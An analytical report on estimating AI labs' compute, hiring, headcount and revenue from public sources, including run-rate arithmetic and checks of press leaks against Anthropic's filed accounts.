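SpaceXAI is also part of a larger company, but almost all of its compute was at the two Colossus sites, and it had not yet begun renting them out. SpaceX has disclosed most of the chip counts. Epoch AI starts from 554,000 H100e at Colossus, allows for a one-in-three chance that part of another group of chips was already running, and adds a modest amount for cloud rentals and smaller sites. Its median estimate is 635,000 H100e, although it gave 615,000 when it launched its estimates in September 2026.

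| Lab | Main route for 2025 | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Power | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Chips | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Power | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta's lab | Chips | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | Sites and company statements | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 |

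OpenAI may have more computing power than DeepMind or less, and the same is true of Anthropic and Meta's lab. DeepMind's growth during 2025 is even less certain than its size, because Epoch AI calls the share it chose for DeepMind in 2024 "a fairly unprincipled guess".

### Which inputs are independent

Two routes that reach the same answer are convincing only if their inputs come from different places. Many of these don't.

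| Input | Where it comes from | Independent of the lab? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts | OpenAI's own disclosure | No |
| OpenAI's $16.3 billion of spending | Press reports | Unclear, as the figures may have originated at OpenAI |
| Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts | OpenAI's memo to investors | Yes, but a rival wrote it |
| Anthropic's $6.8 billion of spending | The Information | Mostly not, as Anthropic's projections lie behind it |
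| Google's and Meta's chip fleets | Epoch AI, from chip makers' accounts, company disclosures and analysts | Largely |
| The labs' shares of those fleets | Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis, guided by company remarks | Partly, but mostly judgement |
| SpaceXAI's chips | SpaceX's statements, with dates partly from satellite images | Partly |

The best of the five estimates therefore relies mostly on OpenAI's own announcement of its capacity, which outsiders mainly converted from gigawatts into chips. Estimating capacity from spending might have revealed an exaggeration, but only if the reported spending was accurate. Nvidia's accounts are independent of OpenAI, but they show only that a company fitting OpenAI's description was a big customer.

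The estimate of Anthropic's spending is somewhat better supported. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* relies on projections that Anthropic made in December 2025, as reported by The Information. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, from the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, cites people with direct knowledge of Anthropic's Amazon bills, which it puts at $2.66 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Spending grew in the fourth quarter and Anthropic also had bills from Google, so a total of $6.8 billion is plausible. The $3.3 billion bill for the following quarter is stronger evidence, because Anthropic had to report it to regulators.

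Errors can also pass from one estimate to another. An overcount of TPU sales would raise Epoch AI's figure for Google's fleet and then its figure for DeepMind. Epoch also uses the mix of Nvidia chips from its OpenAI model in its Anthropic model, so a mistake there would affect both labs' estimates. SemiAnalysis supplies rental prices, the cost of TPUs, and evidence on both DeepMind's and Meta's shares, so these four inputs reflect one firm's view of the industry and are not independent confirmations.

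The same figure can also reappear credited to a different source. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a projection from the newsletter Measured AI that puts Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025. OpenAI's memo gives the same figure, and the projection may repeat it.

### Updating the totals to late 2026

Epoch AI has not yet published totals for the end of 2026, but newer evidence allows rough ones for some labs.

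OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 compute bill at $50 billion in testimony cited by Epoch AI. If spending grew smoothly from the 2025 total, it would reach an annual rate of about $83 billion by December. Rental prices have risen by about 30% in 2026, so $1.70 to $2.20 per H100e-hour is a reasonable range. Dividing spending by that price gives 4.3 to 5.6 million H100e. Power capacity provides a second estimate. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If the added capacity provides as much compute per megawatt as the Abilene site, the total would be 5.6 to 6.8 million H100e. OpenAI will therefore probably have between 4 and 7 million H100e at the end of 2026, and the best guess is the middle of that range.

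Estimates of computing power based on spending can be badly wrong when prices change, as Anthropic's latest bill shows. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about half of the $9.9 billion bill for the third quarter went on short-term compute, which was more expensive than the company's long-term capacity. SpaceX's contract with Google gives an idea of the price difference. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for 110,000 chips (about 280,000 H100e), or about $4.50 per H100e-hour.

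| Part of Anthropic's third-quarter bill | Yearly rate | Assumed price per H100e-hour | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term contracts | $19.6 billion | $1.05–1.70 | 1.3–2.1 million H100e |
| Short-term commitments | $20 billion | $4.50 | 0.5 million H100e |
| Total | $39.6 billion | | 1.8–2.6 million H100e |

Applying $1.05 to the whole bill would give 4.3 million. The split calculation is still crude, because some of the bill covered things other than chips, and Anthropic may have paid less for its short-term compute than Google paid SpaceX. It also gives an average for the quarter, and more capacity was due by December.

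Measured AI projects 5 gigawatts for Anthropic in 2026, which would mean about 4.3 million H100e at the 2025 ratio of compute to power. But that figure may again include power for the whole building. Parekh describes a planned Anthropic site in Louisiana that draws 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable compute. At that ratio, 5 gigawatts of facility power would support only about 3.2 million H100e, which is easier to reconcile with the bill.

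SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, after Anthropic took over Colossus 1. Colossus 2 had grown to nearly 1.5 million by late November, but subtracting Google's 280,000 leaves at most 1.2 million for SpaceXAI at that site, and Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI rent part of that.

The evidence on Google is harder to use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more than DeepMind's entire estimated compute nine months earlier, but many TPUs now go to Anthropic and other customers. Outsiders can't use the shipments to update DeepMind's total without a new figure for its share. There is no newer estimate for Meta's lab either.

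### The labs' share of the world's compute

At the end of 2025, the five labs' median estimates added up to about 6.1 million H100e. Assuming chips take one quarter to deploy, that was about 38% of the world's working AI compute, including about 18% for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The remaining 62% or so ran workloads such as smaller developers' models, recommendation systems, and image and video generators. Ownership was far more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding about 71% of the world's total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

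OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined share of the world's compute is probably rising. In May, Epoch AI expected each lab's compute to grow about fourfold in 2026 and the world's about threefold, which would raise their share from 18% to about 24%. At those relative rates, two labs with a fifth of the world's compute would have about 80% of it within five years. Well before then, their growth would start to depend on how fast manufacturers could make chips, and worldwide chip sales would become a much better guide to how much compute the labs had.

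## Job postings and headcount

A lab also needs people to turn its compute into models and products, and it usually has to advertise for them. A job posting describes work the lab doesn't yet have enough staff to do, so it can reveal a plan months before there is a product. Postings cost almost nothing to collect, but they are easy to over-interpret.

### Turning postings into data

A sound method has five steps:

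1. Save every posting from the lab's own careers page each day.
2. Remove duplicates, and set aside advertisements that stay up for years.
3. Sort the rest by function, using written definitions.
4. Compare each category's share of open roles with the same lab's share in the past.
5. Write down a dated prediction, and what would prove it wrong, before the announcement that could confirm it.

Labs delete old postings, so anyone who starts tracking them late can't easily rebuild the record. Job trackers also disagree widely, so an analyst needs to stick to one; switching between them could show a hiring boom or collapse that never happened. On May 2, 2026, gentic.news' *AI Jobs Report 2026* (2026) counted 64 open roles at OpenAI. An anonymous count from the same month, *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), found 195 sales roles and put them at 29% of OpenAI's total, which implies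 about 670 roles. Rocketlist's *The AI Hiring Index* (2026) counted 952 in July, and FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026) counted 749 on August 21.

FirstIn also lists OpenAI's oldest advertisements. The ten oldest had all been up for at least 1.8 years, and one of them, for a safety researcher, had been up for 3.2. Advertisements this old don't show what OpenAI decided this year. Bernard reported in *Tech Workers Stung by Job Listings That Aren't Real* that some employers advertise jobs they aren't filling. Jobs listed in several cities can also be overcounted. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) count a job listed in four cities as a quarter of a job in each.

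Conclusions from job postings can depend on how the roles are grouped. The anonymous May count classifies 21% of Anthropic's hiring as a compliance push, combining 48 trust-and-safety roles, 25 legal roles and 18 in safety and alignment. But alignment is largely research into making models behave as intended, and without those 18 roles the share is 17%.

A category's share can also fall while the number of jobs in it rises. If a lab goes from 20 research roles out of 100 postings to 49 out of 700, research drops from 20% of its postings to 7%, although the lab is looking for more than twice as many researchers. Both the count and the share are therefore worth recording. Small counts also vary by chance, very roughly by their square root, so a change from nine robotics roles to six may mean nothing.

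### What OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring for

Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's postings, which it last updated on November 25, 2026. Its researchers published a detailed analysis of the labs' open roles in March, using data from early that month: Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*

| Open roles | OpenAI | Anthropic |
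|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles, a year earlier | 18% | 17% |
| Sales and related roles, March 2026 | 28% | 31% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, a year earlier | 11% | 5% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 17% | 11% |
| Research, March 2026 | 7% | 12% |
| Government sales, March 2026 | 10 roles | 10 roles |
| Chip design, March 2026 | 21 roles | None |

The 21 chip roles were 3% of OpenAI's list, so it had about 700 openings, of which roughly 50 were in research.

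The postings were most informative about new products. OpenAI had seven roles in robotics and 15 for a consumer device, including one for an engineer to build the camera system of a portable, battery-powered product. Google DeepMind had two roles for smart glasses and nine robotics roles that pointed to a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. Anthropic was looking for engineers to oversee data centres that outside firms would design and build, and for three lawyers to negotiate data-centre contracts.

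Those Anthropic roles accurately indicated the company's direction, given the huge leases it later disclosed. But Anthropic had announced a $50 billion data-centre programme with the developer Fluidstack in November 2025, so the postings only confirmed a known plan, and the scale of that plan could not be inferred from three vacancies for lawyers.

### Checking the predictions

A company needs chip designers long before it has a chip, so job postings might have revealed OpenAI's custom chip early. The 21 chip roles can't confirm this, because they are from five months after OpenAI and Broadcom announced the project in October 2025. Press reports had also revealed the plan well before the announcement, so a fair test would need archived postings from before those reports.

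An analyst can miss a project even after it is public. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter's analysis of postings at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, found hardware and chip roles only at DeepMind. But it also cites OpenAI's advertisements for camera engineers as a sign of a coming device, so it probably misclassified OpenAI's hardware roles. The anonymous May count makes the opposite mistake, concluding from 60 "hardware/silicon" roles at OpenAI that the company is building its own chips. Many of those jobs were probably for devices and robots.

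Anthropic's lack of postings for chip roles may have misled people too. Denain and Hutcheson took it to mean that Anthropic had no chip programme of its own, but within months The Information reported that the company was in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip. The project may have begun after March, or Anthropic may have left the design to a partner or recruited engineers privately. A lack of postings is therefore weak evidence that a lab isn't working on something.

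The clearest errors come from treating sales hiring as a sign that research has finished. The newsletter found only seven research postings at OpenAI and leaned towards the view that the company's research phase was over. The May count went further, claiming that "the model wars are over" and that sales skill now mattered more than better models. Anthropic's prospectus contradicts that, as customers were evidently still choosing between models on quality. In the third quarter of 2026, models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue, according to 梁 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书里的秘密*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company's growth slowed that quarter partly because its models had lost ground to rivals' in practical use.

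Job postings are better at showing who a company sells to. Wu and colleagues found that most of the sales and marketing jobs at the Chinese lab Z.ai involved selling to businesses, while those at MiniMax were mostly in marketing. In 2025, Z.ai earned 73.7% of its revenue from running models on customers' own equipment, and MiniMax earned about 70% from consumer products. MiniMax also advertised jobs in many more foreign cities and made 73% of its sales abroad, compared with 9.8% for Z.ai. The postings match the revenue figures well, but the researchers already knew those figures when they made the comparison.

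The newsletter deserves credit for writing down predictions for the next 6 to 12 months, but some of them are weak tests of what job postings can reveal. It correctly predicted that Anthropic's revenue would keep surging, though that trend was already obvious. It also expected OpenAI to reveal a consumer device, partly because of leaks, so a correct prediction wouldn't show that postings alone were enough to predict it.

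### Signs of research progress

Some job advertisements describe how a lab trains its models. In March Anthropic was recruiting for a team called Universes, which builds highly realistic settings where models practise long tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers to develop training in which models learn from simulators and from competing against themselves. An outsider can reasonably infer that both labs were investing in these methods, but not whether the methods were working, because a lab might hire more people to extend a success or to fix a failure.

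Recruitment for safety work is similarly ambiguous. In January 2026, *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (Konrad, 2026) described an Anthropic posting for a policy manager who knew about chemical weapons and powerful explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios (*Help wanted*, 2026) that the company regularly hires people with this kind of expertise to test its systems before release. A single posting is as consistent with this routine testing as with the lab having just built a model that could help with such weapons. A sudden cluster of such postings, far above the lab's usual number, would be stronger evidence of a new danger.

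Researchers who change jobs have often seen unreleased models, so they may know more about a lab than its job postings show. The investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were more likely to leave OpenAI and DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse (Fortune, 2025). They may have thought Anthropic had better prospects. They may also have moved for pay or working culture, or because Anthropic was growing rapidly and had many more openings relative to its size.

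### Advertisements for data labellers

Mercor and similar firms recruit people to write and grade the examples that labs use to train their models. Some of this work needs a doctor, a lawyer or a programmer. A rise in these firms' advertisements for tax accountants might mean that a lab is training a model to do tax returns. Such advertisements could be a more direct clue than the lab's own postings because they name the skill.

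The main weakness of this evidence is that data-labelling firms generally keep their customers secret. One advertisement could be for work for several labs, or for a project that only tests models. xAI was an exception because it advertised 27 data-labelling jobs of its own in March 2026, so outsiders could at least tell which lab wanted the work. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had no dedicated roles of this kind at the time.

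A fall in demand for labellers is even harder to interpret. In autumn 2025, soon after xAI had replaced many generalist labellers with specialists, Mercor contractors described online a pay cut of about 35% for generalists. One explanation is that models could now produce or grade simple training examples themselves. If demand for specialists later collapsed at several firms at once, a lab's models might be able to generate and check expert-level work too, which would be a major advance. But labs would also cut back if they ran short of money or found that expert examples no longer improved their models.

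### Research on job advertisements

Economists have had some success using job postings to track new technologies. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Nicholas Bloom and five co-authors searched patents, company earnings calls and job postings for phrases linked to new inventions. They found that early jobs involving a technology are highly skilled and concentrated near where it began, and that hiring spreads over decades to other regions and less skilled workers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, Tania Babina and three co-authors measured US companies' investment in AI from job postings and workers' CVs. Companies that invested more grew faster, mainly by creating more new products.

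Neither result applies easily to a single lab. Both studies cover large numbers of employers, so one company's odd or outdated advertisements have little effect on the average. They also track the spread of existing technologies, whereas outsiders want to know whether a frontier lab has invented something new. Babina's measure works because some companies hire many AI specialists and others hire none. Nearly every technical job at OpenAI involves AI, so outsiders would learn little from counting AI jobs there.

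Even national data on job postings can be inconclusive. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, tested whether postings had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and found little sign of an AI effect separate from the general slowdown in hiring. Identifying AI jobs in the postings is easier than drawing conclusions from them. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a trained classifier that picks out AI-development jobs in US postings from January 2010 to February 2026.

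No published study appears to have tested whether a frontier lab's job postings predict gains in its models' capabilities. Someone with a daily archive of postings could check whether including increases in research hiring makes a forecast of a lab's next ECI score more accurate than extending its past trend. However, Epoch AI's archive covers only two labs, and each has had few major releases since the archive began, so the first results would be weak.

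### Headcount

Total staff numbers are easier to estimate than research plans. Epoch AI takes its figures from company disclosures and press reports, which usually lag behind revenue figures. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* points out that market-research firms also publish estimates, which are often higher. Their estimates for OpenAI have been roughly double the press figures since the end of 2023, and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has cautioned against the higher numbers.

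| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 | Press |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 | Press |
| End of 2024 | about 940 | | Prospectus |
| March 2026 | | about 4,500 | Press |
| September 30, 2026 | about 5,300 | | Prospectus |
| End of 2026 | | 8,000 | Plan, from the press |

The 2023 figures come from The Information. Anthropic's prospectus lists 178 employees for 2023, which is consistent with those figures if it is an average or a mid-year count.

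Anthropic's workforce grew about 2.7-fold a year from the end of 2024, based on the prospectus figures reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives an outside estimate of 4,747 employees in 2026, 10% below the prospectus figure for September. An earlier counting date could explain the difference.

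OpenAI's headcount grew about 2.2-fold a year between late 2023 and March 2026. Its plan to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026 would take about 12 hires a day, a figure that Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* attributes to the *Financial Times*. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) connects the plan with a push to sell to businesses, a market where OpenAI had been losing customers to Anthropic. Rapid hiring can therefore be a response to falling behind, and total headcount doesn't show how many of the new staff will do research.

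### When AI does more of the research

Labs also spend less on staff than on compute. Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that staff made up less than 25% of spending at three AI companies, and compute 54–62%. Anthropic's accounts show a similar split. Its revenue and operating loss for the first half of 2026 imply operating costs of about $17.0 billion, of which 19% ($3.15 billion) went to personnel and 53% ($8.95 billion) to compute and infrastructure.

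The link between staff and progress may be weakening as well. According to 梁, AI now writes 90% of Anthropic's code, and the average engineer produced more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the value of researchers' coding-agent use at OpenAI has recently been doubling about every month. Neither figure measures scientific progress, since most of the extra code could be routine or of little use. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI do the research that produces better AI, and there is already evidence that AI is speeding up the company's research.

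Headcount has kept growing at both labs so far. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, close to Nvidia's $7.2 million (Fried, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). Sales therefore grew faster than staff, which could happen without any change in how the company does research.

If AI takes over much of a lab's research work, a fall in research hiring will be harder to interpret. The lab might have run out of money or ideas, or its models might now do the jobs it would otherwise have advertised. An outsider could start to tell these apart by checking the lab's compute. Fewer research vacancies alongside rapidly growing research compute would fit automation better than a retreat from research, though outsiders can't easily see how a lab splits its compute between research and serving users.

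## Revenue figures in the press, checked against a lab's accounts

A lab earns money from models it has already released, so its revenue lags behind its contracts, buildings and hiring. But revenue is also some of the easiest evidence to check. *Anthropic IPO Preview* points out that until October 2026, Anthropic had published run-rates but no quarterly revenue or profit. Its prospectus then gave several quarters of accounts, so outsiders could check the earlier run-rates and press leaks against them. The 2026 quarters are unaudited, according to Rijo, but Anthropic is legally liable for what it files.

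### How a run-rate is made

Anthropic's formula leaked in May. Willison (2026) quotes it from Reuters Breakingviews, and the prospectus later confirmed it:

run-rate = (usage fees over the last 28 days × 13) + (monthly subscription fees × 12)

A lab that took $2 billion in usage fees over the last 28 days and sells $500 million of subscriptions a month would have a run-rate of $32 billion. The usage fees are multiplied by 13, because thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, which gives $26 billion. The subscriptions are multiplied by 12, which gives $6 billion.

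Usage fees are the volatile part, because customers pay for what they use and can stop at any time. In another post, Willison (2026) repeats an anonymous report that one company spent half a billion dollars in a month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. A bill like that adds about $6 billion to the run-rate, an eighth of the $47 billion that Anthropic announced that month, but only $500 million to the year's revenue if the customer then sets a limit.

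Anthropic also warns that the figure can shift with holidays and can include sales to customers later found to have broken its usage policies (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). Anthropic estimated that those customers brought in 5–7% of its revenue this year (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

The most common mistake is to read a run-rate as a year's revenue. Anthropic's run-rate was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, but its revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. If it sold at the $81 billion rate throughout the fourth quarter, its 2026 revenue would be about $53.5 billion, a third less than the run-rate.

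### Anthropic's run-rates and its filed revenue

Anthropic usually gave its run-rate when it announced a funding round or a big contract, so the dates are irregular. Each growth rate below is the average since the previous figure, assuming the run-rate passed $47 billion on May 10.

| Date | Run-rate | Where the figure comes from | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Anthropic | |
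| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion | Anthropic | 36% |
| April 6 | over $30 billion | Anthropic | 54% |
| May | $47 billion | Anthropic | 49% |
| End of July | over $65 billion | Press reports of an Anthropic update | 13% |
| September 30 | about $71 billion | Ehsan's calculation | 4% |
| October 31 | about $81 billion | Prospectus | 14% |

Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) also gives the February figure. The next two figures come from Anthropic, which announced the $30 billion figure along with a chip deal (Anthropic, 2026) and said in its May funding announcement that it had crossed $47 billion "earlier this month".

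These figures go out of date quickly. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* put Anthropic's recurring revenue at $8 billion and its valuation at $380 billion. Anthropic only reached that valuation in the February round, when its run-rate was already $14 billion.

To compare run-rates with a quarter's revenue, an outsider has to estimate the average rate during the quarter. If sales grow at a steady percentage, the average is

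average run-rate = (end − start) ÷ ln(end ÷ start)

For the first quarter of 2026, treating the $30 billion as the figure for the end of March:

($30 billion − $9 billion) ÷ ln(30 ÷ 9) ≈ $17.4 billion a year

$17.4 billion ÷ 4 ≈ $4.36 billion

Anthropic's accounts show revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year and $11.555 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $4.731 billion for the first quarter. The estimate is about 8% too low.

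There is no run-rate figure for the end of June, so the second-quarter estimate relies on interpolation. Steady growth from $47 billion on May 10 to $65 billion at the end of July would have put the run-rate at about $57 billion on June 30. The average run-rate for the quarter is then about $46 billion, and the estimated revenue is $11.5 billion. Dating the $47 billion figure to May 1 or May 20 instead changes the revenue estimate to $11.9 billion or $11.0 billion, respectively.

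| Quarter of 2026 | Filed revenue | Estimate from average run-rate | Closing run-rate ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | $4.36 billion (8% low) | $7.5 billion (59% high) |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $11.5 billion (1% low) | $14.4 billion (24% high) |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $16.4 billion (3% low) | $17.8 billion (5% high) |

The last column shows the result of estimating quarterly revenue by dividing the latest run-rate by four. The error is large when sales are growing 50% a month and small once growth slows.

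The close matches in the middle column are partly luck. Adding the February figure of $14 billion, which should improve the first-quarter estimate, lowers it to $4.09 billion, 14% below the accounts. One reason is that a 28-day total reflects sales about two weeks earlier, on average. At the first quarter's pace, sales grew by about 20% in two weeks. Raising $4.09 billion by 20% gives $4.9 billion, 4% too high. Growth was slower in the second quarter, but the same correction would make that estimate about 10% too high. The method is therefore accurate to within perhaps 10–15%, which is enough to show whether the run-rates were real.

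Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, was extremely sceptical of Anthropic's $30 billion run-rate, according to Willison. Willison trusted the run-rates because misleading investors about them would be securities fraud, and the prospectus would soon expose it. The accounts support Willison. Revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter is an annual rate of $46 billion. Anthropic must have been selling at about that rate in the middle of the quarter, when it announced a run-rate of $47 billion.

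### Gross and net sales

Comparing two labs' revenue is harder than checking one lab's, because labs count sales through cloud companies differently. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense (gross reporting). OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft (net reporting).

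Whether a lab reports gross or net revenue depends on whether it is the "principal" in the sale, meaning that it controls the product and is responsible for delivering it, or only an agent. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. In an internal memo, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic of inflating its figures by reporting gross revenue. Anthropic kept this method in its prospectus (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, First Read*, 2026).

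A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower its revenue figure by only 6–10%. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so that implies the cloud companies keep very roughly 12–20% of those sales. On a net basis, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been about $15.3–15.9 billion instead of $17.0 billion, still more than 50% above OpenAI's $10 billion.

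That adjustment restates Anthropic's revenue on OpenAI's basis. Restating OpenAI's revenue on Anthropic's basis might close more of the gap, but it would require knowing how much Microsoft earns from selling OpenAI's models. That amount may be large, given how many chips Microsoft uses to run those models for its own customers. Gross revenue is probably the better measure of how much customers use a lab's models, while net revenue is closer to what the lab can spend on research.

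### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has filed no prospectus, so outsiders depend on what it tells investors and what people then tell reporters. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the third-quarter figure to one person familiar with the matter. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 collects the other leaked results in *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). Its figures for OpenAI's losses come from the *Wall Street Journal*, which Dina also cites in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

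| | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $6.7 billion | $10 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | | nearly 50% | 144% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion | about +$2.2 billion | +$2.5 billion |

The companies' adjustments may differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of $13 billion in the third quarter.

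Run-rate arithmetic can also expose mistakes in the press. On September 29, The News International's *OpenAI's revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) reported in its text that the rate had risen by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. 凤凰网 puts the rate at about $50 billion at the end of September. The reported revenue of $10 billion for the quarter fits the lower figure. A 70% rise to $50 billion would have started from about $29 billion and averaged about $39 billion a year over the quarter, which gives $9.7 billion of revenue, within 3% of the reported amount. A 70% rise to $70 billion would have brought in $13.6 billion. The headline writer probably mistook 70% for $70 billion.

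OpenAI's growth came mainly from business customers. Business sales doubled during the quarter to about half of revenue, which means they rose from roughly $2.5 billion to $5 billion, while consumer sales rose from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion.

### How accurate the leaks were

Several outside figures for Anthropic can be compared directly with its accounts.

| Item | Figure before the accounts | Filed figure | Error |
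|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 revenue | $4.8 billion | $4.73 billion | 1% high |
| Q2 revenue, forecast | $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion | 6% low |
| Q2 compute spending, forecast | about $6 billion | $5.6 billion | 7% high |
| Q2 operating profit, forecast | $559 million | $974 million | 43% low |
| Q3 revenue | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion | 1% low |
| Q3 adjusted operating margin | 11% | 15% | 4 points low |

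The forecasts of second-quarter revenue and profit are Anthropic's own, according to press reports that Augment collected. The third-quarter figures came from Bloomberg, and Mowshowitz cited them a few days before Anthropic filed its results.

The revenue figures were all accurate. The profit figures were much less accurate, because profit is a small difference between two large numbers. If a company has $11 billion of revenue and $10.5 billion of costs, its profit roughly doubles if revenue is 5% higher and costs stay the same. Leaked profit figures are therefore a poor basis for estimating how much a lab can afford to spend on research.

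Accurate leaks aren't independent estimates. Before the filing, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reported first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion and second-quarter revenue above $11.5 billion, and both figures were correct. Drafts of the prospectus had already leaked, so a match this close probably means someone had seen the same accounts.

Cape Fear Advisors worked out one figure from public evidence. Anthropic's first prospectus left out its third-quarter accounts but gave the quarter's revenue as 86 times that of the fourth quarter of 2024. Cape Fear multiplied the 2024 figure by 86 and got about $16.9 billion, a week before Anthropic reported $16.956 billion.

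Net losses are the least useful figures. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes convertible into its shares. Its operating loss was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash. The net loss was nearly five times Anthropic's operating costs, which were about $17 billion.

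### What revenue growth implies about capability

Companies keep paying for a model only if it is useful to them, and they can usually switch to a rival's. So if a lab's sales grow quickly for several quarters, it has probably released a series of increasingly useful models. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue depended heavily on recent models, which supports this view because customers were clearly not paying for an old product out of habit.

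Spending by existing customers also suggests that Anthropic's models improved. According to Rijo, the company's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that the same customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue in the third quarter was 12.3 times as high as a year before. If the retention figure applies to that quarter, customers from the previous year accounted for roughly three-quarters of sales. Sales staff can persuade a company to try a model, but they are less likely to persuade thousands of companies to spend nine times as much on one that hasn't improved.

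Revenue can still move without capability, or in the opposite direction:

- A price cut lowers revenue for each piece of work, even if the model is better. Agents that work for hours use far more computing per task than chatbots, which raises revenue even if much of that work is wasted.
- A lab short of chips has to turn customers away or limit their use, and a lab that gives more of its compute to research has less to sell.
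- Customers compare models with what else is available. A lab's sales can fall because a rival has released something better, while its own models are still improving.

An unreleased model brings in no revenue from customers unless the lab's staff use it to improve the products the lab sells. Even perfect revenue figures therefore reflect past releases, and outsiders can infer very little from them about a model the lab is holding back.

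### Anthropic's slower third quarter

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. The third quarter was also the first in the accounts in which the company added less revenue than in the quarter before, $5.4 billion compared with $6.8 billion. Other explanations fit these figures better than a sharp slowdown in Anthropic's research, which they would imply if revenue growth tracked capability closely.

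Lower prices account for a little of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts cost the company about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back would raise growth from 47% to 52%. The true effect is probably smaller, since lower prices also encourage customers to use more.

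Competition probably mattered more. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled because users disliked its Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 models, its data retention terms put some customers off its Fable model, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery to competitive models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. But competition can explain only part of Anthropic's slowdown. Even if Anthropic had won all of the roughly $2.5 billion that OpenAI added in business sales, and had cut no prices, its growth would have been about 74%, still only half the previous quarter's rate.

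Some people also blame summer, when companies use less AI. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% over the same months, after a period of slower growth, so summer can't have been a serious obstacle for everyone. It may have hurt Anthropic more, because about half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers.

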